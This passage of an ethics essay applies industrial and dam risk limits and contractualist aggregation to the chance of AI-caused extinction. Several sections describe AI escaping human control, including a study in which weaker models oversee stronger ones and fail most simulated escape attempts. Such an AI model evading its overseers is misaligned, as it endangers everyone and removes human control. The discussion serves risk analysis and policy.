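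The Dutch line for industrial sites had α = 2 and *C* = 0.001 a year for each site. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues write in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that the government developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied gas and later applied it to chemical plants and other major hazards. It was a reference line, so local authorities could approve a site above it if they gave reasons. Post (2023) explains in *Modernisering omgevingsveiligheid* that from January 2024 the rules instead mark out areas of concern around each site for fires, explosions and toxic clouds.

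Britain's criterion pairs one death toll with one frequency. HSE regards a risk as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is more likely than once in 5,000 years. It has been reluctant to enforce this kind of limit. Its guidance on chemical sites describes a policy of not forcing operators to reduce risks that are a concern only because of the total number of deaths. But its *COMAH Safety Reports* tells inspectors to consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a precaution costs too much.

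For American federal dams, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) uses a line with three parts. (It plots the chance of failure against the deaths that failure would cause, which is slightly different from an FN curve.)

- If a failure would kill up to ten people, its chance should be below 1 in 10,000 a year.
- Between ten and 1,000 deaths, the chance must fall in proportion to the deaths, which keeps expected deaths at 0.001 a year.
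- Above 1,000 deaths, the line stays flat at 1 in 1 million a year.

The case for repairing a dam is stronger if it lies above the line, but such a dam isn't automatically unacceptable. The line flattens because the Bureau thinks reducing even smaller risks would eventually cost too much and take money away from dams that are much more likely to fail. Officials should still look for practicable improvements, especially where many people could die.

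Only the Dutch line is averse to catastrophe throughout. The flat part of the American line is more lenient toward larger disasters, since it allows a dam that could kill 100,000 people to cause 0.1 expected deaths a year, a hundred times as many as a dam that could kill 1,000.

Even the Dutch have not applied their aversion consistently. *How safe is safe enough?* notes that cost-benefit studies of Dutch flood defences count every death equally, however many people die at once. Jonkman and colleagues estimated that one area, Zuid-Holland, had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a flood that would kill nearly 1,600 people on average. That risk was about 100,000 times the limit for a single industrial site.

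### Extending the lines to 8 billion deaths

The next table shows the highest yearly chance of an accident that each limit would allow. The figures for Britain extend HSE's point by assuming α = 1.

| Deaths | Dutch industrial line | British point, extended | US dam guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
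| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 6.4 × 10²² | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of 100 at ten deaths and by a factor of 64 quadrillion at 8 billion. The American guideline would permit the shared version of our policy every year, with its 8,000 expected deaths, while the Dutch line would permit extinction about once in five trillion times the age of the universe. Much of this gap comes from small choices about the shape of a line. If the American line kept sloping instead of flattening, its limit at 8 billion deaths would be 1 in 8 trillion. With α = 2, the British limit would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

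None of these regulators had extinction in mind, and the Bureau of Reclamation says its guidelines make no broader claims about what risks society should accept. Each limit also applies to a single site or dam. TU Delft shows that the Dutch constant matches a national limit divided among 1,000 sites. With only one site, the same formula would give a constant of 1 instead of 0.001, making the limit a thousand times looser.

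No one could check whether an activity met the Dutch limit at 8 billion deaths. Jonkman and colleagues report that even for ordinary industrial accidents, estimates can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineers' judgment. If an analysis put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10²², the chance that the analysis was wrong would be far larger. It would be more reasonable to take from these limits the general idea that larger accidents should be rarer, and to argue about extinction separately.

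### What people prefer

Experiments mostly contradict the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 statement that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than a few severe ones. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the more catastrophic option. Three found catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed.

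In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) found an aversion to multiple deaths. They asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain, or for all 100 to face independent 1-in-100 risks of death. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death, which avoids a 26% chance of two or more deaths. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the study, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

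Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger found a similar preference for road accidents. People's choices fitted a formula in which an accident with *N* deaths counts as *N*^0.84, so 100 deaths in one crash count as much as about 48 deaths in separate crashes. Some participants said that officials are to blame for frequent small accidents, whereas a rare large one is bad luck. But in a study by Itaoka and colleagues that included nuclear accidents, people were averse to catastrophes, perhaps because they dread nuclear accidents more.

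Some of the 13 results are weaker than they look. Keller and Sarin asked people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would give everyone a 10% chance of death, while giving all of it to the northerners would lower their risk to 5% and leave the southerners at 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as favouring catastrophe, because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable. But the standard deviation only rises from 2.96 to 3.00 deaths, a difference nobody would notice. The participants were almost certainly choosing what was fair, as their answers to a separate question about fairness suggest.

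People's choices also depend on how the question is worded. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leaves exactly 400 dead, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people (78%) chose the gamble when the question described deaths, but 72% chose the certain result when it described lives saved. When Druckman's question described both, 43% chose the certain result. Most of the studies also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence of how people would compare thousands of separate deaths with a small chance of extinction. And if people prefer one large accident because they can't grasp large numbers, as some psychologists think, their preference is a poor guide to what is right.

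### Accidents as warnings

Some analysts wanted to express aversion to large accidents as a formula in which the societal impact of *N* deaths in one accident is proportional to *N*^α, with α greater than 1. If α is 2, one accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 10,000 accidents that kill one each. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that the evidence doesn't justify this or any other formula based only on the number of deaths. One reason is that people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. A coach crash on an icy road may kill 40 people but reveal little about the safety of coaches, while a leak that kills one laboratory worker may reveal a danger to a whole city.

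This explains why a small accident can rightly cause more alarm than a large one, but it doesn't make deaths in a large accident worse. It also suggests a better reason for caution about shared risks than any power of *N*. Suppose officials have underestimated the danger of our policy, and the true chance of death is one in 100,000. In the separate version, about 80,000 people would die instead of 8,000, and officials could notice the excess and stop before exposing anyone again. In the shared version, they would almost certainly see no deaths, just as they would if their estimate were right. They could repeat the policy for years without learning of their mistake, because no one would die before the event that killed everyone.

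## What do the three answers say when billions face a chance of dying in an AI catastrophe?

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, each person's chance of dying in it would equal the chance that it happens. Unlike the farmers under the flight paths, nobody could hope that the victim would be someone else. If its probability is 1%, your own risk is 1% too. (If half of humanity would die and everyone were equally likely to be in that half, your risk would be 0.5%.)

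### Estimates from near zero to 90%

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists this estimate with earlier ones by Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The table also includes figures from Google's chief executive (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, 2025), the physicist Max Tegmark (The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025) and the AI researcher Yann LeCun (*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, 2025).

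| Person | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Sundar Pichai | 10% | AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity |
| Max Tegmark | 90% | A highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat |
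| Yann LeCun | Negligible | Powerful AI escapes human control |

These figures measure different things. Only Hubinger's has a deadline. Amodei's includes disasters that people would survive, and Tegmark's applies only if somebody builds a highly advanced AI. Losing control of AI might not kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same month, wrote that if it happens "most people could die".

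Unlike the figures for road deaths, none of the estimates comes from counting past events. According to Axios, a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But if Hubinger is right, AI is more likely to kill the average person in the next decade than everything else put together, since between 7% and 8% of the world's population dies in ten years from all causes. Even if the true figure were a hundred times lower, the risk would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, the level above which British regulators consider a risk to the public intolerable.

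One company or one new model may add much less risk. If 50 releases contributed equally and independently to a total risk of 10%, each would add about 0.2%. A company that stopped might lower the total by less than its own share, because competitors could build the same thing a few months later.

### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has proposed the strictest well-known limit. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Russell said that humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year. His reason, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, is that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

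Published estimates of the chance that an asteroid wipes us out within a century range from about one in a million to one in 300 million. The higher estimate matches Russell's limit, and using the lower one would make the limit 300 times stricter. The argument also has a gap much like the one in Weinberg's argument about natural radiation. We put up with asteroids because we have no choice, and that doesn't entitle anyone to add an equal danger.

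Russell has given a second reason, quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His meltdown figure is much stricter than actual regulation. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American reactor operators must show a chance of reactor failure below one in 10,000 a year, and a chance of a large release of radiation below one in a million. Tightening the one in 10,000 limit by the same factor of ten to a hundred would give a limit between one in a million and one in 100,000, or 8,000 to 80,000 expected deaths a year.

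But making the limit only ten to a hundred times stricter for human extinction than for a meltdown is a small adjustment. Someone who counts expected deaths would tighten the limit in proportion to the number of people killed, and extinction would kill 8 billion, far more than a hundred times the toll of any reactor accident.

Russell concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Hubinger estimates a risk roughly ten times as high, which would make AI one million to ten million times too dangerous.

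Individual complaints alone can't justify a limit this strict. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 million is a hundredth of what British regulators call broadly acceptable for one person, and about the same as the risk of driving one mile. The case for the limit has to be based on the number of people who would die (80 a year, on average) or on the value of humanity's survival.

### Aaronson's two percent

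The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is at the other extreme. In *Should GPT exist?*, which he wrote in February 2023 while working at OpenAI, he defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that we could all learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confesses that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, interprets this as a rule about policy: Aaronson wouldn't halt AI development if the chance of extinction were below 2%, because so much else threatens us and AI might save us from it. Aaronson does hope that AI will help with other crises, but in the original, 2% is the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge. The reason for taking the risk affects whether other people could reasonably object to it. A 2% risk of death shortens the expected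 life of someone with 40 years left by almost ten months. They might accept that loss in return for protection against pandemics and nuclear war, but they could reasonably refuse it if the benefit were that physicists found out what came before the Big Bang.

A Faust parameter also describes what one person would accept, whereas everyone bears the risk. Häggström makes a similar point with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge and at least asks his passengers first. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström won't name an exact limit of his own, but he puts it far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be well over 10%. He thinks AI companies must show that the risk is small before they release a model.

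### What Compton may have said

People often cite the first nuclear test, Trinity, as a precedent. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether an atomic explosion could set off a chain reaction in the air and destroy all life. The story goes that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided how small the chance had to be for the work to continue. But the number varies from one account to the next:

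- Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats this.
- *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* has less than three in 100,000, in a story it calls apocryphal.
- Yiu (2020), in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, quotes the original source, a 1959 magazine feature in which the novelist Pearl Buck recalled a conversation with Compton. The figure there is approximately three in one million.

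Yiu's quotation shows that Buck gave three in a million as the limit above which Compton would have stopped, and wrote that the calculated risk was "slightly less". With today's population, a risk of three in a million would mean 24,000 expected deaths, compared with about 2,700 for one in three million and 240,000 for three in 100,000.

Compton may never have had such a limit. Hans Bethe, who ran the project's theoretical division, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that igniting the atmosphere was "simply impossible". Still, three of the project's physicists ended their report on the question, which Häggström quotes, by calling further work "highly desirable". The story is weak evidence of what a responsible official would accept, since it rests on one journalist's memory of one conversation, 14 years after the test.

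*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark wrote with three students, defines the Compton constant as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. They had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in simple games. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in a debate but only 9% of the time in a simulated escape. They warn that the games are simplified and that the method needs more realistic tests, so we can infer little from these rates about the chance of extinction. Tegmark's more useful suggestion is that AI companies should publish their estimates of the Compton constant, because "they have to calculate the percentage."

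### Thresholds without a number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the most careful account of how such a number could be used. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits how likely and severe a harm may be, from a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. They want companies to set risk thresholds and then use them to decide which capabilities call for extra safeguards. They think a risk threshold should inform these decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A strict rule would also tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates.

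They don't propose an acceptable probability for extinction, and copying one from another industry would be hard. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they report acceptable yearly probabilities from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

At a meeting in 2025, experts from AI companies, government and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed whether to borrow such limits for AI. American aviation rules say that a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants saw two obstacles to a similar limit for AI: the systems are new and constantly changing, and people use them for almost anything. Others pointed out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. These obstacles make the risk hard to measure, but they don't explain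 why people should have to accept a greater chance of death from AI than from an aircraft.

The clearest threshold proposed in 2026 covers how bad a harm would be but not how likely it is. Anthropic has lobbied the US Congress to pass a draft bill that would let the government block a dangerous AI model. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the government could do so only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent death or serious harm, or if the model might cause $1 billion of damage. (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the first figure as more than 50 people.) If we read the first condition as 50 expected deaths, a 1 in 160 million chance of extinction would meet it, which is close to Russell's limit. But a danger that builds up over years might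 never count as imminent.

Other proposals do not set an acceptable level of risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies create a hazard scale for AI like the one for nuclear facilities. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues suggest in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that developers model their risks and regulators compare the results with a limit that policymakers set in advance. Governments decide what risk is acceptable in the other dangerous industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, but for AI the companies still mainly decide.

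### Four probabilities

The next table shows what four chances of extinction mean for one person and for everyone. It assumes a person with 40 years left to live. As before, *H* is that person's complaint against certain death.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | One person's complaint, proportional discounting | Average loss of life per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | *H*/1,000,000,000 | 1.3 seconds |
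| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | *H*/1,000,000 | 21 minutes |
| 1% | 80 million | *H*/100 | 5 months |
| 10% | 800 million | *H*/10 | 4 years |

Whether a release is permissible depends on what people would lose without it. Suppose a new AI model would save each of 10 million users ten minutes of chores a day for a year, and that escaping an hour of chores is worth a tenth as much as gaining an hour of life. Each user gains the equivalent of about six hours of life, and together they gain the equivalent of about 170 whole lives. For the cutoff view, let the threshold be Daniel Bernoulli's 1 in 100,000. The verdicts are:

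| View | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional discounting, one by one | Release | Release | Don't | Don't |
| Proportional discounting, adding up | Release | Don't | Don't | Don't |
| Cutoff view, one by one | Release | Release | Don't | Don't |
| Cutoff view, adding up | Release | Release | Don't | Don't |
| Full weight × chance that anyone dies, one by one | Release | Release | Don't | Don't |
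| Full weight × chance that anyone dies, adding up | Release | Don't | Don't | Don't |
| Full weight, whatever the odds | Don't | Don't | Don't | Don't |

At 1% and 10%, every view forbids the release. Nearly all suggested cutoffs for ignoring small chances are far below 1%, so they make no difference at the levels Hubinger and Hinton have in mind.

The full-weight view and proportional discounting also give the same answer if we use the more defensible version of the full-weight view, which multiplies the complaint by the chance that at least one person dies. In an extinction, that chance is the same as your own chance of dying. Only the version that ignores probability gives a different answer, and it would forbid crossing the street because, as Häggström observes, even a careless step into the road has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

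If the risk of death is one in a million, the three views disagree about the release. People who add up complaints will forbid it, because 8,000 expected deaths outweigh benefits worth 170 lives. If there were a billion users instead of 10 million, the benefits would be worth about 17,000 lives and they would allow it. People who compare complaints one by one will allow it in both cases, because each user's benefit is worth six hours of life and each person's expected loss is only 21 minutes. People who apply a cutoff will also allow it in both cases, because they ignore a risk this small.

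Häggström calls 8,000 deaths "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on" but hesitates to forbid the release on that basis alone, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large number reminds him of Pascal's wager. That caution seems excessive at one in a million, since people take chances of that size seriously when they buy insurance or design aircraft, and even Monton wouldn't ignore them. The comparison with Pascal fits better if we include people who might live in the future. Bostrom cautiously estimates their number at 10¹⁶, so a one-in-a-million risk means 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström considers counting future people an impractical detour, since the risk to people alive today is reason enough for concern.

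### One patient against everyone

The choice between adding up complaints and comparing them one by one matters much more when someone needs AI to stay alive. Suppose a patient will certainly die unless a new model discovers a cure, and the model has a 10% chance of killing everyone. With proportional discounting, the patient's complaint against withholding the model is 0.9 *H*, because the cure doesn't protect them from the catastrophe. Everyone else's complaint against releasing it is 0.1 *H*. If we compare complaints one by one, we have to release the model, even though this causes 800 million expected deaths for the sake of one patient.

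This is the choice between Bob Johnson's leg and a Californian's life on a much larger scale, but the full-weight view no longer helps. It favored saving the Californian because somebody there was certain to die. Here, probably no one will die, so it gives the same 0.1 *H* as proportional discounting. Limited aggregation might help if a 10% chance of death is close enough to certain death for complaints about it to add up, but that is harder to defend at 1%. A contractualist who finds the verdict absurd will probably need something like Frick's separate principle about large losses of life.

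It's also unclear how much of the probability we should discount. Before Trinity, the atmosphere either could ignite or couldn't. The objective chance was zero all along, and the physicists' uncertainty was only ignorance. Much of the uncertainty about AI may be similar, because the way a company trains a model may already have settled whether the model will turn against people. Steuwer discounts for objective chance but not for ignorance. Without a limit, that would give everyone a full complaint against anything we can't rule out, including Trinity. In Dust, however, we know that somebody will die but not who. With AI, we don't know whether anyone will die, and a workable version of Steuwer's view has to discount for that, even if it never discounts for ignorance about who will die.

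Smith's account of rights gives a stronger result. If we have a right against actions that could kill us without anything abnormal happening, then whether building superintelligence infringes that right depends on how much explanation a catastrophe would need. Christiano expects we would permanently lose control of superintelligence if we built it without better methods of alignment, and Hubinger says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping it under control. If they are right, a catastrophe would need no more explanation than a loaded gun going off, and building superintelligence without better methods would infringe everyone's rights even if the probability of catastrophe were low. If a catastrophe would instead require several unlikely failures of good safeguards, Smith's account would give little reason to object to building it.

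### Two percent, 35 times

Häggström has another objection to using a Faust parameter as a limit. If 2% is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next one, and for every model from every other company. When each release has an independent chance *p* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* of them is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 2%, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so the total risk is just over one half. At one release a month, the total risk would reach that level in less than three years.

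| Risk per release | Total risk after 12 releases | Total risk after 35 releases | Releases until the total passes one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.5% | 50.7% | 35 |
| 1% | 11.4% | 29.7% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 693 |
| 1 in 1 million | 12 in 1 million | 35 in 1 million | about 693,000 |

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* applies the same formula to repeated attempts to keep AI under control. It defines the "control half-life" as the time until the chance of having failed reaches 50%. Taking the risk half as often doubles that time.

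The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose the whole 2% comes from doubt about whether a particular alignment method works, so either all 35 models are safe or the first one kills us. The total risk is then 2%, however many models come out. But companies keep changing their methods and their models keep getting more capable, so later releases bring new risks, some of which may be larger than 2%. The true total could therefore be well below one half or above it.

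A run of safe releases would be some comfort, but less than people might expect. If we start by thinking the risk per release is equally likely to be 2% or zero, then after 35 releases without a catastrophe we should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that it is 2%.

### A limit on what?

A 2% limit could apply to one release, one company, one year or the whole development of AI. Russell's limit is for a year, Aaronson's is for a single bargain, and Hubinger's estimate is for a decade. Freitas Groff (2023) notes in *AI Reference Classes* that a yearly rate makes sense for some risks, such as asteroids, while others come from a one-time event, such as an invention. At Russell's limit, the total risk would reach one in a million after a century and 50% after 69 million years. At a yearly limit of 2%, it would reach 50% in 35 years.

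Koessler and colleagues explain that a limit on part of a risk has to be stricter than a limit on the whole. American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of flying debris, toxic gas and blast waves. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. If society accepted a total extinction risk from AI of 2% and expected 35 equally dangerous releases, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

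The most sensible unit is the total risk from AI over a person's lifetime, because that is what each person can complain about. It doesn't matter to you which company's model kills you, just as it didn't matter to the neighbour which of a thousand factories did. A limit per release is easy to evade by splitting one large update into several small ones. It would also miss what happens before release, and Häggström points out that companies have to run a model internally to test it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, uses the training run as its unit and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal that will be hard to reach with the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

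A limit on total risk doesn't settle how much risk each company may add. Suppose five companies each create an independent risk of 2.1%, for a total of about 10%. If one stops, the total falls to about 8%. But if all five are racing to build the same dangerous system, the total may hardly change when one drops out. Each could then truthfully say it adds almost no risk, although together they put everyone at a 10% risk. Koessler and colleagues warn against counting competitors' expected systems as part of the baseline, because every company could then excuse its own recklessness by pointing to everyone else's. One way to avoid this is to set the limit on total risk first and give each company a share of it, whatever the others do.

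With a limit as low as Russell's, measuring the risk is an even bigger problem than dividing the total. When he was asked in the lawsuit for a reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction, he said it was very difficult, partly because we don't understand how these systems work. Nobody could show by testing that a model's yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million. His limit therefore amounts to a ban on the most dangerous systems until somebody can prove they are safe. Touzet and colleagues call for research on AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

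### What people get in return

Unlike the aircraft over the farms, advanced AI might benefit nearly everyone. If it led to medicine that added five years to each person's life, a 1% risk of extinction would be a good gamble even for a child with 75 years ahead, who would lose nine months on average. Under proportional discounting, nobody would then have a complaint, as long as the only alternative was never having the medicine.

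The alternative to getting advanced AI now is more likely to be getting it later and more safely. About 63 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that AI could prevent all of those deaths, and that waiting a year would remove a 1% risk of extinction. Waiting would then let 63 million people die but save 80 million on average. To remove a 10% risk, it would be worth waiting almost 13 years. The case for waiting is even stronger if AI would prevent only some deaths, or if we count years of life, since most of the people who die during the wait would be old. But each person who dies during the wait would have a stronger complaint against it than anyone has against a 1% risk. So a contractualist who compares complaints one by one, and has no separate principle about numbers, would have to side with those who would die waiting.

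People could also consent to the risk. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell told AFP that governments are letting companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". One round of the real game carries about a 17% chance of death, which is within Hinton's range. The comparison is also about consent, since most people never agreed to take the risk.

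Asking each person for consent wouldn't work. Häggström accepts that if everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and that anything less isn't really informed consent, because some people can't opt out. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be much better than letting a few companies decide. But the leading companies are American, and only about one person in 24 lives in the United States. An American election could authorize the risk to Americans, perhaps even those who voted against it, but everyone else would face the same chance of death without having had a vote.

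## Does a tiny cut in each person's risk give anyone a claim to protection?

Suppose a research programme would lower the chance that some catastrophe kills everyone by 1 in 10,000. Among 8 billion people, it would prevent 800,000 deaths on average. But each person's risk would fall by only 1 in 10,000, which is worth about a day and a half of life to somebody with 40 years left. Under proportional discounting, each person's complaint against a government that refuses to fund the programme is *H*/10,000. A cost-benefit analyst would add these complaints together and probably fund the programme. If we instead compare people's claims one by one, a single patient who will die without treatment has a claim to the money 10,000 times as strong as that of anyone the programme would protect.

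### Ten patients or 100 million people

In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, Curran (2022) turns this into an argument against longtermism, the view that we should often give priority to improving the far future. In the main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can fund either treatment for ten patients, who will all die without it and almost certainly recover with it, or research on AI security in a country of 100 million people. Everyone in the country faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. Expected deaths would fall from 100 to 50, so the research would save 50 lives on average, compared with about ten for the treatment.

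Curran argues that Arthur must treat the patients unless he is allowed to add up complaints without limit. Ex ante, each patient has a complaint of almost *H*, and each member of the public has one of *H*/2,000,000. Compared one by one, the patients' complaints are clearly stronger.

Limited aggregation would help the public only if the public's complaints are close enough in strength to the patients'. Curran proposes the Sacrifice Test to decide what is close enough. Your complaint about a small harm can count against another person's large harm only if you would be allowed to let them suffer it to avoid the small harm yourself. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but most people think he has to cross. Curran therefore concludes that tiny risks of death can't be added together to outweigh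 near-certain death.

Harry risks only his own life, which weakens the test. If crossing the road gave each of 100 million strangers a one-in-2-million chance of death, he would kill 50 people on average to save one child, and it is far from obvious that he should cross.

Judging by outcomes would favour the research if people's risks were separate. About 100 people would die without it and about 50 with it, which outweighs the ten patients. But an AI catastrophe of this kind kills the whole country or nobody, and there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Curran therefore gives each of the 100 million people a complaint about death and discounts it by the difference the research makes to its probability. That brings it back to *H*/2,000,000. Nor may these complaints add up under limited aggregation, because Arthur couldn't tell the patients that other people would have died in their place.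 He is almost certain that nobody would have. (Steuwer argues that any version of limited aggregation built on outcome-based complaints faces a dilemma, which strengthens the case for the ex ante version.)

| Theory | Separate risks | One shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up all complaints | Research | Research |
| Ex ante, one by one | Patients | Patients |
| Ex ante, limited aggregation | Patients | Patients |
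| Ex post, one by one, with numbers breaking ties | Research | Patients |
| Ex post, limited aggregation | Research | Patients |

In the published version of *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that a person's claim to protection depends on how much the protection lowers their risk, even when the catastrophe is quite likely. A programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% does no more for each person than one that lowers it from 0.01% to zero. Curran allows, though, that people in grave danger may deserve some extra weight.

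Another way to rescue the research is to decide which complaints may add up before discounting any of them. Everyone in the country would then have a complaint about death, which is as serious as the patients' complaints, and after discounting, the 100 million complaints would add up to 50 *H*. Curran objects that this approach would never let us open a flight path over an island with one inhabitant, however tiny the risk to that person. Death is so much worse than a longer flight that the passengers' complaints would be excluded before we considered how unlikely the death was.

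### The volcano

Governments often protect people from unlikely disasters, and Curran's reasoning seems to imply that this is wrong too. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million residents of a city. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money would save one patient, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives on average. But each resident's claim is only *H*/2,000, so contractualism favours Donald. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept.

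The proposed solution is to judge whole programmes by their outcomes. A government that protects many places against many disasters can expect to save somebody eventually, and that person's complaint is close to *H*. Curran thinks this doesn't work for catastrophes like extinction, because we would need an impractical number of projects before we could expect one of them to save anybody.

But with the numbers in the volcano example, it would take 1,386 such projects to reach a 50% chance of saving anyone. Curran also admits that, unless we allow limited aggregation, one patient who will otherwise certainly die would still take priority over a programme with a 70% chance of saving many lives. And officials could add a useless project to a good programme and justify it as part of that programme.

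If the probability of extinction is 10%, even a programme that removed the whole risk would probably save nobody, because extinction probably wasn't going to happen. But that can't make the programme less important than a flood barrier that is certain to save one person. Curran suspects that no moral theory can consistently stop the minor complaints of millions from outweighing one person's life and also let us prevent catastrophes. Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that rejecting longtermism on purely moral grounds creates severe theoretical problems, and that it is more promising to object that we can't reliably affect the far future.

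### Malaria nets

In Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, an essay from 2023, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply similar reasoning to charity. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets treated with insecticide. Their argument has three steps:

1. Contractualists should prevent one grave harm rather than any number of trivial ones, as in the case of Jones and the football fans.
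2. The same is true of chances of harm. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the others saves two lives on average and helping Amy saves half a life, but Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as any of theirs, so we should help her.
3. A donation for nets lowers some people's risk of death by much more than a donation to prevent extinction lowers anybody's.

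For the last step, the essay cites estimates of a one in a million chance of extinction by asteroid and a 1 in 30 chance from the worst man-made threat other than AI. It says people often assume prevention could lower the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000, and it multiplies the figures together. Multiplying makes sense only if prevention removes a ten-thousandth of the existing risk, which for the 1 in 30 threat would lower each person's risk by 1 in 300,000. A basis point normally means 0.01 percentage points, which would be a reduction 30 times as large.

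Counting future people hardly helps the case for prevention. Any particular future person will exist only if one particular sperm out of about 2 trillion meets one particular egg out of some 350,000, so we can barely improve that person's prospects. We might instead owe a justification to future people in general, whoever they turn out to be. Fischer and a co-author reply that most of us don't care about justifying ourselves to people in the far future, so on this view contractualism would no longer explain why morality motivates us. But our lack of concern for people is a poor reason to deny them a claim.

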